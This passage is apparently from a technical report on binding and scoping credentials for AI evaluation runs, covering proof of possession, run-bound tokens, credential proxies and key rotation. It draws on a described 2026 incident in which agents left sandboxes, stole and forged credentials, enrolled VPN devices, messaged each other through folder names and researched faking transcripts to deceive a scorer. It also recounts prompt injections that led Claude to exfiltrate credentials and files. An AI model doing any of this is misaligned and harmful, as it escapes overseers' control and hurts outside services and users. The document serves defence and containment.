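$$\mathrm{SHA256}(\text{certificate}) = h$$

A thief who finds the token in a log can't complete step 3 with the right certificate, because that requires the private key. If the thief connects with a different certificate, the hashes don't match.

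Replacing the certificate makes the old token useless to the workload as well, so the two have to be renewed together. Many load balancers end the encrypted connection themselves and forward the request inside the network, so the certificate never reaches the store unless the load balancer passes it on. The store must accept a forwarded certificate only from the load balancer. Otherwise a caller could attach somebody else's certificate, which is public, without holding its private key.

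### A signed proof with each request

RFC 9449, a 2023 standard, defines Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which puts the proof in the request instead of the connection. The workload creates a key pair and sends the issuer a small signed statement containing the public key. The issuer verifies the signature and writes a hash of the key into the access token.

The workload then signs a new proof for every request. For a download from the package store, it might contain the following:

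```
{
  "jti": "7f3a91c2",
  "htm": "GET",
  "htu": "https://packages.example/tools/parser-2.1",
  "iat": 1791374460,
  "ath": "(hash of the access token)"
}
```

These fields give the proof a unique identifier, the type of request, the address, the time and a hash of the token. The public key $K$ travels in the proof's header. The store checks that the fields match the request and the token, that the proof is recent, and that

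$$\mathrm{Verify}_K(\text{proof}) = \text{true} \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{SHA256}(K) = h$$

where $h$ is now the key's hash in the access token. A thief who copies the token and one proof can at most repeat the same kind of request to the same address for a short time, and not even that if the store remembers the identifiers it has already seen. The proof doesn't cover the body of a request, so encryption has to protect an upload from changes on the way.

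DPoP works through load balancers because it doesn't depend on the connection. But it requires a signature for every request, and both the workload's software and the service have to support it.

### A key that can be copied, and a key that can only be used in place

Neither standard helps if an agent can read the private key file, because it can then copy the key along with the token and use both anywhere.

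Software signs each AWS request with a secret that it never sends to the service, so someone who intercepts a request can't use it to sign another. But the software gets that secret from the metadata service, and a thief who copies it can sign requests from any machine.

A security chip such as a TPM can sign with a key without releasing it. Containers often have no access to such a chip, but another program can hold the key for them. In a service mesh, for example, a proxy next to each workload receives the certificate and key and makes the workload's connections. An agent in the container can send requests through the proxy, but it can't copy the key unless it can read the proxy's files or memory. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho note that in some meshes all the workloads on a node share one proxy, which therefore acts for all of them.

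While the agent controls the workload, it can still have the chip or proxy sign whatever it likes. Once responders remove the agent, a token tied to a key that can't leave the chip or proxy becomes useless to it almost immediately, whereas a copied bearer token would keep working until it expired.

DPoP needs one more check to stop a stolen credential from working on another machine. While an agent has access to the key, it could sign proofs dated in the future and send them elsewhere for later use. A service can prevent this by sending a fresh random value, called a nonce, that the next proof must contain.

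The same distinction matters for an issuer's signing key. Trackr points out that moving the key into a cloud key service stops anyone from copying it, but an attacker who takes over the issuer can still have the service sign forged tokens. Trackr recommends putting a separate signing program in front of the key to check each token's subject, audience and lifetime before signing.

### What each limit stops

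The next table compares how the limits restrict a thief who has copied a cloud credential or token, assuming every service involved enforces them.

| Situation | Allowed address range | Amazon's comparison with the original machine | Proof, with the key in a file | Proof, with a key that can't leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thief uses the copy from outside the network | Refused | Refused | Refused, unless the thief copied the key too | Refused |
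| An agent uses the credential on the compromised machine | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| The thief sends requests through another machine inside the permitted network | Accepted | Refused | Refused, unless the thief copied the key too | Refused |
| The thief uses a stolen VPN key to join the network, then uses the copy | Accepted, if the range includes VPN traffic | Refused | Refused, unless the thief copied the key too | Refused |

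Nothing in the table stops an agent on the compromised machine from using the credential. An agent elsewhere can also use that machine as a relay, sending it instructions so that requests come from the right address with the right key. The control script on Hugging Face's workers gave agents this ability. In either case, the agent can do whatever the credential's permissions and target allow until people remove it.

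Network checks and proof of possession each block some uses of copied credentials that the other would allow. A network check refuses an outsider who has copied both the token and its key, and proof of possession refuses a token copied without its key, even if the request comes from inside the network. An operator who can use only one should choose a key that can't leave the machine. If the key would be stored in a readable file, an agent with a command line can copy it as easily as the token, and Amazon's comparison is probably the better choice.

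### How a VPN key turns an outsider into an insider

A VPN lets a device at one location join a private network at another, so a device outside the network's physical location can still pass a network location check. In one case, agents used a single reusable key to enroll 181 devices in Hugging Face's network.

1. A device outside the network presents the enrollment key, which is a bearer credential.
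2. The device creates a key pair of its own. The VPN records the public key and gives the device a network identity, in this case that of an automated testing machine.
3. Other machines accept the device's connections because its identity allows them.
4. When the device contacts an internal service, the request arrives by a permitted route.

After step 2, the device has a genuine identity and its own private key. The internal service has no basis for refusing the request, because the only sign of theft was that the device shouldn't have been able to enroll.

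Tailscale can store a device's private key in a TPM so that nobody can copy it, though the company turned this off by default on Linux and Windows after problems with some users' hardware. Storing the key this way would not have helped here, because the enrollment key let each sandbox register a new key, so the agents had no need to copy a testing machine's.

Proof of possession for tokens has the same weak point. An issuer ties a token to whichever key the caller proves it holds. If a thief can present a stolen bearer token to the issuer along with a new key, the issuer will return a valid token tied to the thief's key. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho therefore want proof of possession for both the platform's credential and the access token a workload gets in exchange. Ordinary Kubernetes tokens are bearer tokens, which is another reason to limit where a workload can exchange them.

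To protect a VPN, an operator has to control which devices can join it. For workloads without a cloud identity, Tailscale recommends single-use enrollment keys instead of reusable ones. Its customers can also require one of their own machines to approve each new device. That machine could check that a device enrolling as a testing machine has an address in the range the testing machines use. A service can also treat VPN traffic as coming from a separate network and give it less access than machines in the data centre have.

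Logs from both ends of each connection help find devices that got through. If an outside device sends no logs of its traffic, the internal machines it contacts still record the connection, and an automated comparison can flag the missing record.

### Alerts for credentials used somewhere else

Where a network rule would break too much, an operator can at least watch for credentials being used in the wrong place. GuardDuty, Amazon's threat-detection service, raises a high-severity alert when someone uses a virtual machine's credentials from an address outside AWS. Thieves could avoid this alert by using the credentials from their own AWS account until AWS (2022) added an alert for use from another account. The severity drops to medium if that account has the same administrator as the victim's.

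Amazon has since extended these alerts beyond virtual machines. *[Update] Amazon GuardDuty Can Now Detect Misuse of Leaked Amazon ECS Credentials* (Usuda, 2026) describes the July 2026 addition of ECS, Amazon's container service. AWS says the newer alerts cover ECS tasks and Lambda functions, which are short programs that Amazon runs on demand. They may not cover a Kubernetes pod's own role. GuardDuty can detect the use of a credential through another account's VPC endpoint only for services that log network activity at endpoints.

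GuardDuty may also stop sending alerts while the thief is still using the credential, because its model comes to classify continued use from the same outside location as expected. Trackr notes that AWS doesn't publish how long this takes. Responders should investigate the first alert fully and not assume the thief has gone because the alerts stop.

An alert arrives only after somebody has used the credential, and a thief may need just one request to read a password. According to Delinea, Hugging Face has promised to enforce network origins more strictly and to provide tools that flag tokens used from unexpected places.

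### Changing addresses and shared gateways

Cloud machines are temporary, and their addresses get reused. If an operator allows 10.0.1.20 for a training job and forgets to remove it afterwards, the next machine with that address gets the same access. Amazon's comparison needs no such list, but it uses only a machine's primary address, so a request can fail when a pod sends it from another of its node's addresses, even though the credential never left the node.

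Shared gateways make a location check much less precise. Suppose 400 pods reach an outside package service through one gateway, and the service accepts requests only from that gateway's public address. The check blocks the rest of the internet, but any pod can still use a token copied from another. A separate gateway for the evaluation pods would at least let the service distinguish their requests from the other pods' requests.

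Gateways also cause false alarms. If an organisation sends all its cloud traffic through a hub network in another AWS account, or through a gateway in its own offices, GuardDuty can flag ordinary requests as theft. AWS suggests suppressing alerts for that account or address. This will also hide alerts about a thief whose requests leave through the same gateway, so operators should keep the suppression as narrow as possible and watch the gateway's own logs.

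## How can credentials be tied to one evaluation run and its environment?

A service can use a network address to confirm that a request came from the evaluation network, and a private key to confirm which machine sent it. Neither identifies the evaluation run when hundreds of runs share a network and several share a machine. OpenAI designed its research environment to give each run an isolated container, but many of those containers used the same package-store credential, so the store couldn't tell from the credential alone which run had sent a request.

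A run-bound credential identifies the run and its environment, and it gives access only to the resources that the operator registered for that run. To use such credentials, the operator needs a record of each run that the agent can't change, and services that check each request against that record.

### From the scheduler to the service

The scheduler is the program that decides when and where workloads start. In a full design, it works with the issuer and the services as follows.

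1. An operator submits an evaluation. The scheduler creates a record with a new run number, the environment, the permitted targets, the services the run needs and the latest time it may end.
2. The scheduler starts the container and adds the pod's unique identifier, which the cluster assigned, to the record.
3. The container asks the issuer for a token for the storage service. It sends the platform token that Kubernetes put in its file, but no run number.
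4. The issuer verifies the platform token, reads the pod's identifier and looks for an open run with that pod. If there isn't one, it refuses.
5. The issuer signs a token that names the run, the environment and one audience, with only the permissions in the record.
6. The storage service makes its usual checks. It then compares the token's run with the label on the requested bucket, and the token's environment with its own.
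7. When the run ends for any reason, the scheduler closes the record. The issuer stops issuing tokens for the run, services refuse the tokens it already has, and the scheduler deletes the pod.

For step 7, each service has to query the scheduler or receive a list of closed runs, which brings the same delays as any other online revocation check. The issuer can provide a fallback by never letting a token outlast the run's deadline. If $t$ is the time of issue, $L$ the normal lifetime and $t_{\text{end}}$ the deadline, then

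$$\text{exp} = \min(t + L,\ t_{\text{end}})$$

If a run must stop at 15:00, a token issued at 14:55 that would normally last 15 minutes is set to expire at 15:00 instead of 15:10. A service that never contacts the scheduler will then refuse the token after the deadline, but if the run stops early, the service will still accept the token until 15:00.

The operator can write the agent's instructions from the same record. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside organisations that test its Claude models' cyber abilities to state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt. It also asks them to give this scope to a monitor that can end the run. If an operator writes the prompt, the monitor's rules and the permissions separately, the three may not match. The prompt might allow the agent to use a machine that its credential doesn't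 open.

Such a mistake could waste a run and make the agent more likely to leave its intended scope. Anthropic warns that agents often look for other ways to finish when a target is offline or a task can't be completed, which raises this risk. Before each run, the operator should use the run's own credential to check that the permitted target responds.

The record should identify a target by something unique. In one of the incidents Anthropic reported in July 2026, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, so a rule that permitted the name would also have permitted the real site.

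### Why the workload must not choose its own run

If the container could put a run number in its token request, an agent in run 4128 could ask for a token for run 4127, and the issuer would sign it. Every later check would pass despite the wrong run number, because the issuer's signature would be genuine and the token's fields would match run 4127's bucket.

The scheduler has to set the run number and targets, and the issuer has to take the environment from its own configuration. Otherwise, an agent could add a production database to its list of targets and receive a token for it, or change its environment and get a production token during an evaluation run. The workload can safely request less access, such as a token for only one of its registered services.

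Some shortcuts accidentally let a workload choose which run it belongs to. An operator might put the run number in a pod label for the issuer to read. Anyone who can create or edit pods could then choose the number. At Hugging Face, the storage driver's tokens allowed agents to create pods anywhere in the cluster. In a cluster that relied on labels, agents with such tokens could have joined any run. If the issuer looks up the pod's unique identifier instead, a pod that the scheduler didn't start belongs to no run and gets no token. The labels on storage buckets need the same protection.

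OpenAI's exchange service for customers lets an administrator write an expression that derives a new attribute from the incoming token, such as `openai.production`, which might be true only for the main branch of a repository. Access rules can then require that attribute. If the incoming token already contains a field called `openai.production`, OpenAI ignores it and uses only the value it derived.

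### Two runs at the same time

In an invented example, evaluation runs 4127 and 4128 use the same test, container image, Kubernetes service account and node. Both start at noon UTC on 7 October 2026 and must stop by 15:00. Each run may write only to its own bucket, `results-4127` or `results-4128`.

An issuer that looked only at the service account would treat the two containers as one workload. Their pods have different identifiers, however, so the issuer can find a separate record for each. It gives run 4127 this token for the storage service:

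```
{
  "iss": "https://issuer.eval.example",
  "sub": "spiffe://eval.example/run/4127/agent",
  "aud": "https://storage.eval.example",
  "iat": 1791374400,
  "exp": 1791375300,
  "jti": "5d0c91e2",
  "run": "4127",
  "environment": "evaluation",
  "permissions": ["results-4127:write"]
}
```

The token lasts 15 minutes, and investigators can search the logs for its `jti` identifier. The last three fields are specific to this organisation, so the developers have to make the storage service reject any token that lacks them.

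The storage service accepts requests only from the evaluation network. The operator stops run 4127 early, at 12:10. The table shows six attempts to use the token, five at 12:05 and the last at 12:12.

| Attempt | Result | Check that refuses it | If that check were missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to `results-4127` | Accepted | None | Not applicable |
| Write to `results-4128` | Refused | Target: the permissions list only `results-4127` | The bucket's run label would not match the token |
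| Write to production storage | Refused | Signature: production does not accept the evaluation issuer's key | The audience and environment would both be wrong |
| Download from the evaluation package store | Refused | Audience: the token names only the storage service | The token has no permissions for packages |
| Write to `results-4127` from a server outside the evaluation network | Refused | Network location | The attempt would succeed |
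| Write to `results-4127` at 12:12, after the run has ended | Refused | Run status: the scheduler has closed the record | The token would work until 12:15 |

Two or more checks cover most of the refused attempts. The network check has no backup because this is a bearer token.

For the same reason, the token would work for the agent in run 4128. If that agent got a copy at 12:05, it could write to `results-4127` from inside the evaluation network, and every check would pass. The run number limits what the token opens but doesn't restrict who can use it. In July, agents posted credentials for one another on a message board, so operators should expect tokens to move between runs. An agent that collected tokens from 20 other open runs could change the results of those runs, whereas a single shared storage credential could open every bucket.

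To stop this, the operator can tie each token to a private key kept outside the container. Alternatively, the scheduler can give each run its own network address and record it, so the storage service can refuse run 4127's token when it comes from run 4128's address.

### Parts that already exist

No single standard covers the whole design, but an operator could assemble most of it from identity systems already in use.

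SPIFFE, the workload identity standard, can supply the subject in the example token. A SPIFFE identity is written like a web address, and an operator can put the name of the environment or run in its path. OpenAI's guide for SPIFFE users has an example with one audience, a five-minute lifetime and `ns/production` in the path. A workload registered for several identities can choose which one to request, so an evaluation container should be registered only for its own run's identity.

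The guide also recommends matching the exact identity for privileged workloads. It allows a wildcard at the end of a rule when every identity with the same prefix should have access. With run numbers, a wildcard can match the wrong run. A rule for `run/4127*` also matches run 41270, while `run/4127/*` does not.

A GitHub Actions token identifies the job that requested it by repository, branch and `run_id`, and by environment if the job uses one. GitHub fills in these values and signs the token, so the job's code can't alter them. But anyone who can edit the job's settings file can name an environment there, so the operator has to protect the production environment with rules, such as requiring a person to approve each job that uses it.

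A service may not be set up to use the run number in a token it receives. OpenAI's exchange service compares each field with a value an administrator saved in advance, and it allows one rule for each pairing of identity provider and service account. This works well for a repository, branch or environment, because these rarely change. For simultaneous runs, the operator would need software that creates a service account and a rule for each run and removes them afterwards.

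Cloud sessions handle large numbers of runs more easily. On AWS, whoever starts a temporary session for a role can attach a session policy, and the session then allows only what both the role and the policy allow:

$$P_{\text{session}} = P_{\text{role}} \cap P_{\text{policy}}$$

If all 500 runs share a role that can write to 500 buckets, a session policy can limit each session to one bucket. Session tags, which are labels attached to a session, can set a similar limit with one permanent rule instead of a policy for each session. For example, the scheduler tags a session `run=4127`, and the rule allows each session to write only to the folder that matches its tag.

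The issuer has to start the session, because an agent that could start its own might leave out the session policy and get everything the role allows, or give itself another run's tag. EKS Pod Identity avoids part of this problem because Amazon's service adds the cluster, namespace and pod tags. Those tags identify the pod, but the operator still has to match each pod to its run.

When a request passes through several services, the link to its run can be lost. For example, if an agent's search tool calls the storage service with the tool's own token, the storage service may be unable to tell which run the request came from. Transaction tokens, a proposal from the Internet Engineering Task Force's OAuth working group, are meant to keep such context attached to a request. When the request enters an organisation's systems, a central service issues a short-lived signed token containing an identifier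 for the whole transaction and details such as who started it. Each internal service passes the token on and can't change the details without breaking the signature. If those details included the run number, the storage service could check it even when the request came through the search tool.

Transaction tokens don't prove who is calling, so each service still has to authenticate its caller. They are also meant for services within one organisation's trust boundary, so they would not limit an agent at an outside company. The specification was still a working-group draft in 2025, and its details could change. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho's document is also a draft, but deployments don't have to wait for it. The run-bound design depends most on the signed token format and token exchange, which are finished standards.

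### Keeping environments apart

The `environment` field in the example token is only as reliable as the issuer that writes it. If one issuer serves both evaluation and production, an agent that steals its signing key can set the field to "production".

If evaluation and production have separate issuers with separate keys, agents who stole an evaluation issuer's key, as they stole the package store's in July, could compromise every evaluation run but no production service. Production services trust only the production issuer, so they reject anything signed with the evaluation key, whatever its fields contain. In the table, production storage therefore refuses the token at the signature check, before reading the environment.

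OpenAI recommends that customers separate production from non-production environments and give each application or workload its own account. Operators should also separate the stores that hold secrets. On July 19, agents read secrets in OpenAI's cloud, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An evaluation run has little need for those credentials, and an agent that obtains them may be able to interfere with the people watching the run.

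If an operator withdraws a stolen key from an outside issuer's published list, OpenAI's exchange service might still accept tokens signed with it for up to ten minutes, because the service normally saves the issuer's public keys for 600 seconds. Disabling the access rules as well would block those tokens sooner.

### What a run leaves behind

A run can create accounts, keys and tokens that outlast its own tokens, such as the administrator accounts that agents made in OpenAI's package store. The simplest protection is to omit permission to create these from every run's record. If a test needs that permission, the service should attach the run number to everything the run creates, and the scheduler should delete it all when the run ends.

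The operator has to keep the results of a run, so a separate program outside the sandbox can collect the files after the agent has stopped, using a credential that the agent never had. If the agent uploaded its own results at the last moment, the operator might be tempted to let its token outlive the run.

Run records would also help responders stop many runs at once. OpenAI is developing tools to halt evaluations by workload type, agent type or task. If the scheduler stored those details in each run's record, the command that halts the evaluations could also close their records, and services would then reject the credentials of every affected run. Cancelling a shared credential, by contrast, also cuts off workloads unrelated to the attack.

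### Keeping the secret outside the sandbox

An operator can also avoid giving the agent any secret. A proxy outside the sandbox receives the agent's request, identifies the run from the connection the request arrived on, and checks the request against the run's record. It then adds the credential, forwards the request and returns only the reply to the agent.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a test that supports keeping credentials out of an agent's sandbox. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code, the company's programming agent, a prompt that told it to read the employee's AWS credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Safeguards in the model had little to detect, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic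 concludes that only limits on the agent's files and network would have worked.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, keeps the user's credentials in the computer's own keychain, outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs. The virtual machine gets a token for that session only, with fewer permissions, and Anthropic can revoke it without affecting the user's access. A Cowork session is similar to an evaluation run in this respect, although Anthropic doesn't describe a list of permitted targets in the token.

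A proxy prevents the agent from copying a credential, but the agent can still misuse the credential through any request the proxy will forward. Suppose the proxy holds a storage key that can write to all 500 results buckets and adds it to every request. The agent in run 4127 can then overwrite all 500 without seeing the key. The proxy could check the bucket name in each request, but it is safer to also replace the key with a run-bound token, so that the storage service rejects requests for the other 499 buckets even if the proxy's check fails. The proxy also has to block requests that return new credentials, since the agent could copy those from the reply.

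Checking only a request's destination is not enough, as Anthropic learned from an outside security report. A malicious file in a Cowork user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's account. The network proxy allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work.

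Anthropic now uses a proxy that intercepts traffic to that service and accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token. An evaluation operator could apply the same rule to every outside service and reject any credential that the proxy didn't supply. Such a proxy would have rejected the Hugging Face user tokens that agents found in July, provided it was the only route out of the sandbox. It would also have to decrypt each request to inspect the credential.

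Anthropic put its new proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. For evaluations of hacking ability, the proxy should probably run outside the virtual machine, where an agent that gains root inside can't change it. If each proxy serves only one virtual machine, the proxy that a request passes through identifies the run it belongs to.

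Separate proxies also limit the damage if an agent takes one over, because a proxy shared by 500 runs holds the credentials for all of them. Anthropic reports that its standard isolation software held up but a proxy it wrote itself failed. Later in 2026, OpenAI had its own models attack the services that its training environments could still reach for metrics, logging and authentication. In almost every service, the models found flaws that gave limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

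A run-bound design adds an issuer, an authentication service that agents can attack. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training tell developers to test every service the model could touch by having models attack it, which would include the issuer. The operator can also prevent the agent from reaching the issuer by letting only the proxy contact it.

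| | The agent holds a run-bound token | A proxy outside the sandbox holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent copy the token to another run or an outside server? | Yes | Not unless it takes over the proxy |
| Can the agent misuse the actions the token allows? | Yes | Yes, if the proxy forwards the request |
| What can the agent use after responders remove it from the sandbox? | Any copy, until the run closes or the token expires | Nothing from this token |
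| What does the operator have to maintain? | Support for tokens in each workload | A proxy that understands each service's requests |

A proxy is better when agents run commands and use only a few services. When a workload uses many services or unusual protocols, writing a safe proxy for each may be impractical, and the operator may have to put tokens in the container. It is then even more important to limit those tokens by run, target and network.

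### What AI developers say they have changed

Anthropic's August 2026 post contains the most specific public advice on credentials for evaluations. Anthropic advises evaluators to run cyber tests by default in a sandbox that can connect only to the model's API, to keep the API keys outside the sandbox, and to verify this setup before every evaluation. It says it follows these practices internally.

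Anthropic has also reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to model weights or customer data, meaning access they hold even when they don't need it. It now requires internal services to verify each other's identity and has retired some shared ones. Most of this work came before the July incidents. The post doesn't mention tying credentials to a run or blocking workloads from their node's credentials.

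OpenAI removed the shared package-store credential before the Hugging Face intrusion, but the other changes it has described mostly concern controls other than credentials. The plan of action in its August report covers network limits, isolation, security testing and monitoring, with no separate item on credential scope. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of how it prepared its Astra model for release, lists isolation, network controls and monitoring among the improvements to its training systems, and doesn't mention credentials.

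OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company reduced standing privileges in its research environment and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. Either change would reduce what a stolen credential can reach, but the post doesn't state which privileges OpenAI removed or whether they belonged to people, workloads or nodes.

OpenAI had already applied some of these ideas to its staff. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* summarises an earlier post about AccessManager, a system that gave researchers and developers only the access they needed, for a limited time.

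Two later statements describe the aim more than the method. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) refers to sandboxes that restrict the model's privileges, inside virtual machines and a cluster cut off from the internet. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* quotes the company on drawing a strict boundary around the resources an agent may use, and building the surrounding systems to enforce it against sustained attempts to break out. A list of permitted targets for each run could define that boundary. The quoted statement doesn't specify whether OpenAI enforces the boundary with credentials, network rules or both.

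## What can well-scoped credentials still not prevent?

A storage service that refuses one run's token for another run's bucket relies on the token's contents and on the issuer that signed it. An agent can get past this check if it can sign tokens itself or get the issuer to sign one it should not have. Narrow tokens also don't restrict credentials that belong to other organisations, or stop an agent from doing harm with access it is supposed to have.

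### A stolen signing key

A thief with an issuer's signing key can write any audience, run number, environment and expiry into a token. Agents did this in July 2026 with keys from both Hugging Face and OpenAI's package store. Trackr argued that separate audiences would have limited the damage from Hugging Face's key, but later withdrew the claim because the thief can write whichever audience the service expects. Proof of possession also fails, because the thief can tie the forged token to their own key. A network check still works because the service does not rely on the token for the caller's address.

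Hugging Face's key was in a Kubernetes Secret. Encrypting the cluster's stored data would not have protected the key, as Trackr explains, because the control server decrypts a Secret for any caller with permission to read it.

An operator can instead keep the key in a hardware security module or a cloud key service, which returns signatures but never releases the key. The issuer then has to request a signature for every token, or 2,500 a minute in the earlier example of 10,000 workloads with five-minute tokens. The issuer also can't create new tokens while the key service is down. Amazon's key service signs at most 4,096 bytes at a time, so a token with a long list of permissions may not fit.

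An attacker who controls the issuer can still request signatures. Trackr recommends a separate signing program for this case, which can also limit the number of requests and keep its own log.

Separate keys for evaluation and production limit a stolen key to one environment, and an operator can divide keys further by purpose. *Decentralized authentication*, NATS's guide to its open-source messaging system, describes an order service that gets its credential from a signing key carrying the service's permissions. A thief with that key should be able to create credentials only for the order service's messages.

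**Rotation** means replacing the key. In a planned rotation, the operator does the following:

1. Publish the new public key next to the old one, and wait until every service has it.
2. Start signing with the new private key.
3. Wait for the last token signed with the old key to expire.
4. Remove the old public key.

After a theft, the operator can't afford the wait in step 3, even though removing the old key immediately also cancels legitimate tokens.

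Services usually save a copy of the issuer's public keys, and some refresh it only every few hours. If responders remove a key at time $r$, and service $s$ refreshes its copy at most $c_s$ later, forged tokens can work somewhere until

$$\max_s\,(r + c_s)$$

Suppose responders remove a key at 15:00. A results store that refreshes its keys every five minutes stops accepting forged tokens by 15:05, but an old dashboard that refreshes every six hours may accept them until 21:00. Operators should find out each service's refresh interval before an incident.

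An operator can detect forged tokens if the issuer records a hash of every token it signs and services report the hashes of the tokens they accept. An accepted token with no matching record is a forgery. Delinea writes that nothing in a forged token shows that it is forged, which leaves rotation as the only remedy, but this check uses evidence outside the token. It detects forged tokens only after a service has accepted them, and the issuer's records must be stored where the thief can't edit them.

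### An issuer that grants too much

According to OpenAI, an agent submitted a forged token with an invalid signature to Artifactory's old token-renewal function on June 26, and the function accepted it and returned a genuine administrator token. Artifactory was responsible for both issuing and checking tokens, so no other program could have rejected them.

Where the issuer and the service are separate, the service can set its own maximum for each issuer. If a token grants the actions $G$, and service $s$ accepts at most $M_s(i)$ from issuer $i$, the caller gets only

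$$G \cap M_s(i)$$

A storage service could limit the evaluation issuer's tokens to writing to evaluation buckets, whatever permissions the tokens contain. In the counting example, an agent that took over the issuer could then write to all 500 buckets but could not read or delete anything, so it would have 500 combinations of action and resource instead of 1,500. It also could not create accounts. This limit has to be in the service's own settings, where the issuer can't change it.

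An issuer can also work as designed and still grant too much access. Hugging Face's cluster gave a node the storage driver's tokens because the cluster's rules allowed the request. Since version 1.33, Kubernetes by default restricts the audiences for which a node may request tokens. According to Trackr, this restriction would very likely not have blocked the request, because almost every pod has a default token for the control server, so the node could already request that audience.

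Trackr recommends comparing the cluster's log of token requests with a list of the pods on each node. A request deserves an alert if the service account has no pod on the requesting node or if the token's lifetime is unusually long. Storage drivers commonly run on every node, so the 24-hour lifetime might have been the clearer sign at Hugging Face. Trackr warns that the list of pods can stop updating for a month without anyone noticing.

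### Credentials that belong to someone else

Even if a laboratory scopes an agent's credentials perfectly, the agent may find more useful ones on the internet. According to Delinea, agents in the July incident used credentials that were already public to access four accounts at four outside services. They used one account as a relay and staging point, another to store data, and the other two only to read.

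Only the owner of a user token can narrow its scope. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes a fine-grained type that the owner can limit to specific resources, such as one model. All 14 user tokens that agents found on July 10 allowed writing. If an owner had limited one of them to a single existing model, agents could not have used it to upload a dataset.

Many owners don't set such limits. *Hugging Face token exposure*, by NHI Mgmt Group, reports that Lasso Security found 1,681 valid exposed tokens, which gave access to 723 organisations' accounts. Of those tokens, 655 (39%) had write access. The study dates from 2023, so it doesn't show how common such leaks are now.

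Owners and hosting platforms can scan for leaked tokens and cancel them. A laboratory can scan the datasets and saved web pages that it gives its agents, remove any credentials and tell the owners. But scanners can miss encoded tokens. Delinea reports that Hugging Face's first automated scan of the agents' captured traffic found very few secrets, and that the company recovered about four times as many after it reproduced the agents' method of encoding data.

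The laboratory can also control outbound traffic, but the controls have to cover the routes it provides on purpose. In May, agents sent write requests with leaked Hugging Face tokens through WebCache, which OpenAI had set up to give some workloads controlled internet access. Since the July incident, OpenAI has barred high-risk workloads from direct or indirect internet access and allows them at most a cached service. If such a cache returns only stored pages and drops any credential in the request, an agent can't use a leaked token through it, even one it finds in a stored page.

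### Harm within the permissions

An evaluation run needs permission to write its own result, and it can use that permission to write a false one. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the July incident extensively researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. The agents wrongly believed the automated scorer would check whether they had solved the task in the intended way. OpenAI saw similar attempts to deceive the scorer, but none changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

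Agents can also use a permitted action to communicate. Before July, agents left notes as files in Artifactory. After OpenAI rebuilt the store, the agents put messages in folder names instead. Any field that one run can write and another can read could carry messages, so an operator has to separate the runs' storage as well as their permissions.

A workload with a correct, read-only token can still receive something harmful. On July 9, an agent exploited a flaw to make Artifactory save a container image under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload downloaded the image, but if one had, its credential would have passed every check. Operators can prevent this by having workloads identify images by a hash of their contents and refuse any that don't match.

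To catch misuse in general, the operator has to examine what the agent is doing. OpenAI is expanding its use of software that reads models' written reasoning and actions. It says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. A separate review system flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the records OpenAI tested. These are OpenAI's own preliminary results, obtained after it knew what to look for.

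Changing the tasks and instructions may also help. OpenAI's 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In another preliminary test, the system prompt and surrounding software from one of OpenAI's products reduced models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the test by a factor of more than 100. An evaluation meant to measure a model's full ability may have to leave out those restraints.

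### Were broad credentials or weak isolation to blame?

Security writers disagree about the main lesson of the July incident. Those who emphasise identity blame credentials that gave too much access, while others blame OpenAI's failure to separate its agents from one another and from the internet.

Laurie (2026), in *What the First AI Agent Hack Showed Us About Identity Security*, argues that the exploit only created an opening, and that identity controls determined how far the intrusion spread. He concludes that "containment is increasingly an identity property". Laurie is a chief technology officer at Ping Identity, which sells identity products. Delinea makes a similar argument in an article that recommends several of its own identity products.

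Their case is strong for what happened inside Hugging Face, where agents relied mostly on credentials. Delinea counts only 271 of about 17,600 recorded actions in the phases where the agents moved between internal systems. Trackr points out that a person with the shared connector credential would have gained the same administrative access within hours. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, which comes from a security training organisation rather than an identity vendor, also finds that once agents could run code, they advanced mainly by using exposed service credentials. It also recommends isolating whatever runs code.

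Delinea lists five controls that held at Hugging Face and classifies four of them as authorization decisions. But one of those four, the private link and address list that kept agents out of the main production database, was a network control, so the list also supports the case for network separation.

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026), security engineer Horatau points out that OpenAI ran each agent in its own container but let all of them use one package store, which linked them to one another and to the internet. He writes that browser makers have long assumed that an attacker will eventually break out of a sandbox, and that OpenAI did not plan for this.

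The best evidence for Horatau's view is that agents reached the internet through the rebuilt store on July 8, after OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new workloads. OpenAI later removed Artifactory from the research environment.

The case for network controls mostly holds for OpenAI, and the case for narrower credentials for Hugging Face. If OpenAI's sandbox had had no route out, the agents could not have attacked Hugging Face, however broad Hugging Face's credentials were. But Hugging Face had no control over that sandbox and has to expect attackers from anywhere, so narrower credentials and a block on the metadata service would have done more to protect it. The seven-step summary by Akamai, which sells network security, includes both a permitted network path at the start and, later, a single credential "scoped to everything instead of to one thing".

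### Testing whether services refuse

An operator can check the limits by sending each service credentials that it should refuse. The operator first sends a correct request from the right place, which must succeed, because a broken service that refuses every request would otherwise seem to pass every test. The operator then changes one thing at a time, because if an expired token also comes from the wrong network, a refusal doesn't show that both checks work.

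| Credential that the service should refuse | How to get it | Likely fault if the service accepts it |
|---|---|---|
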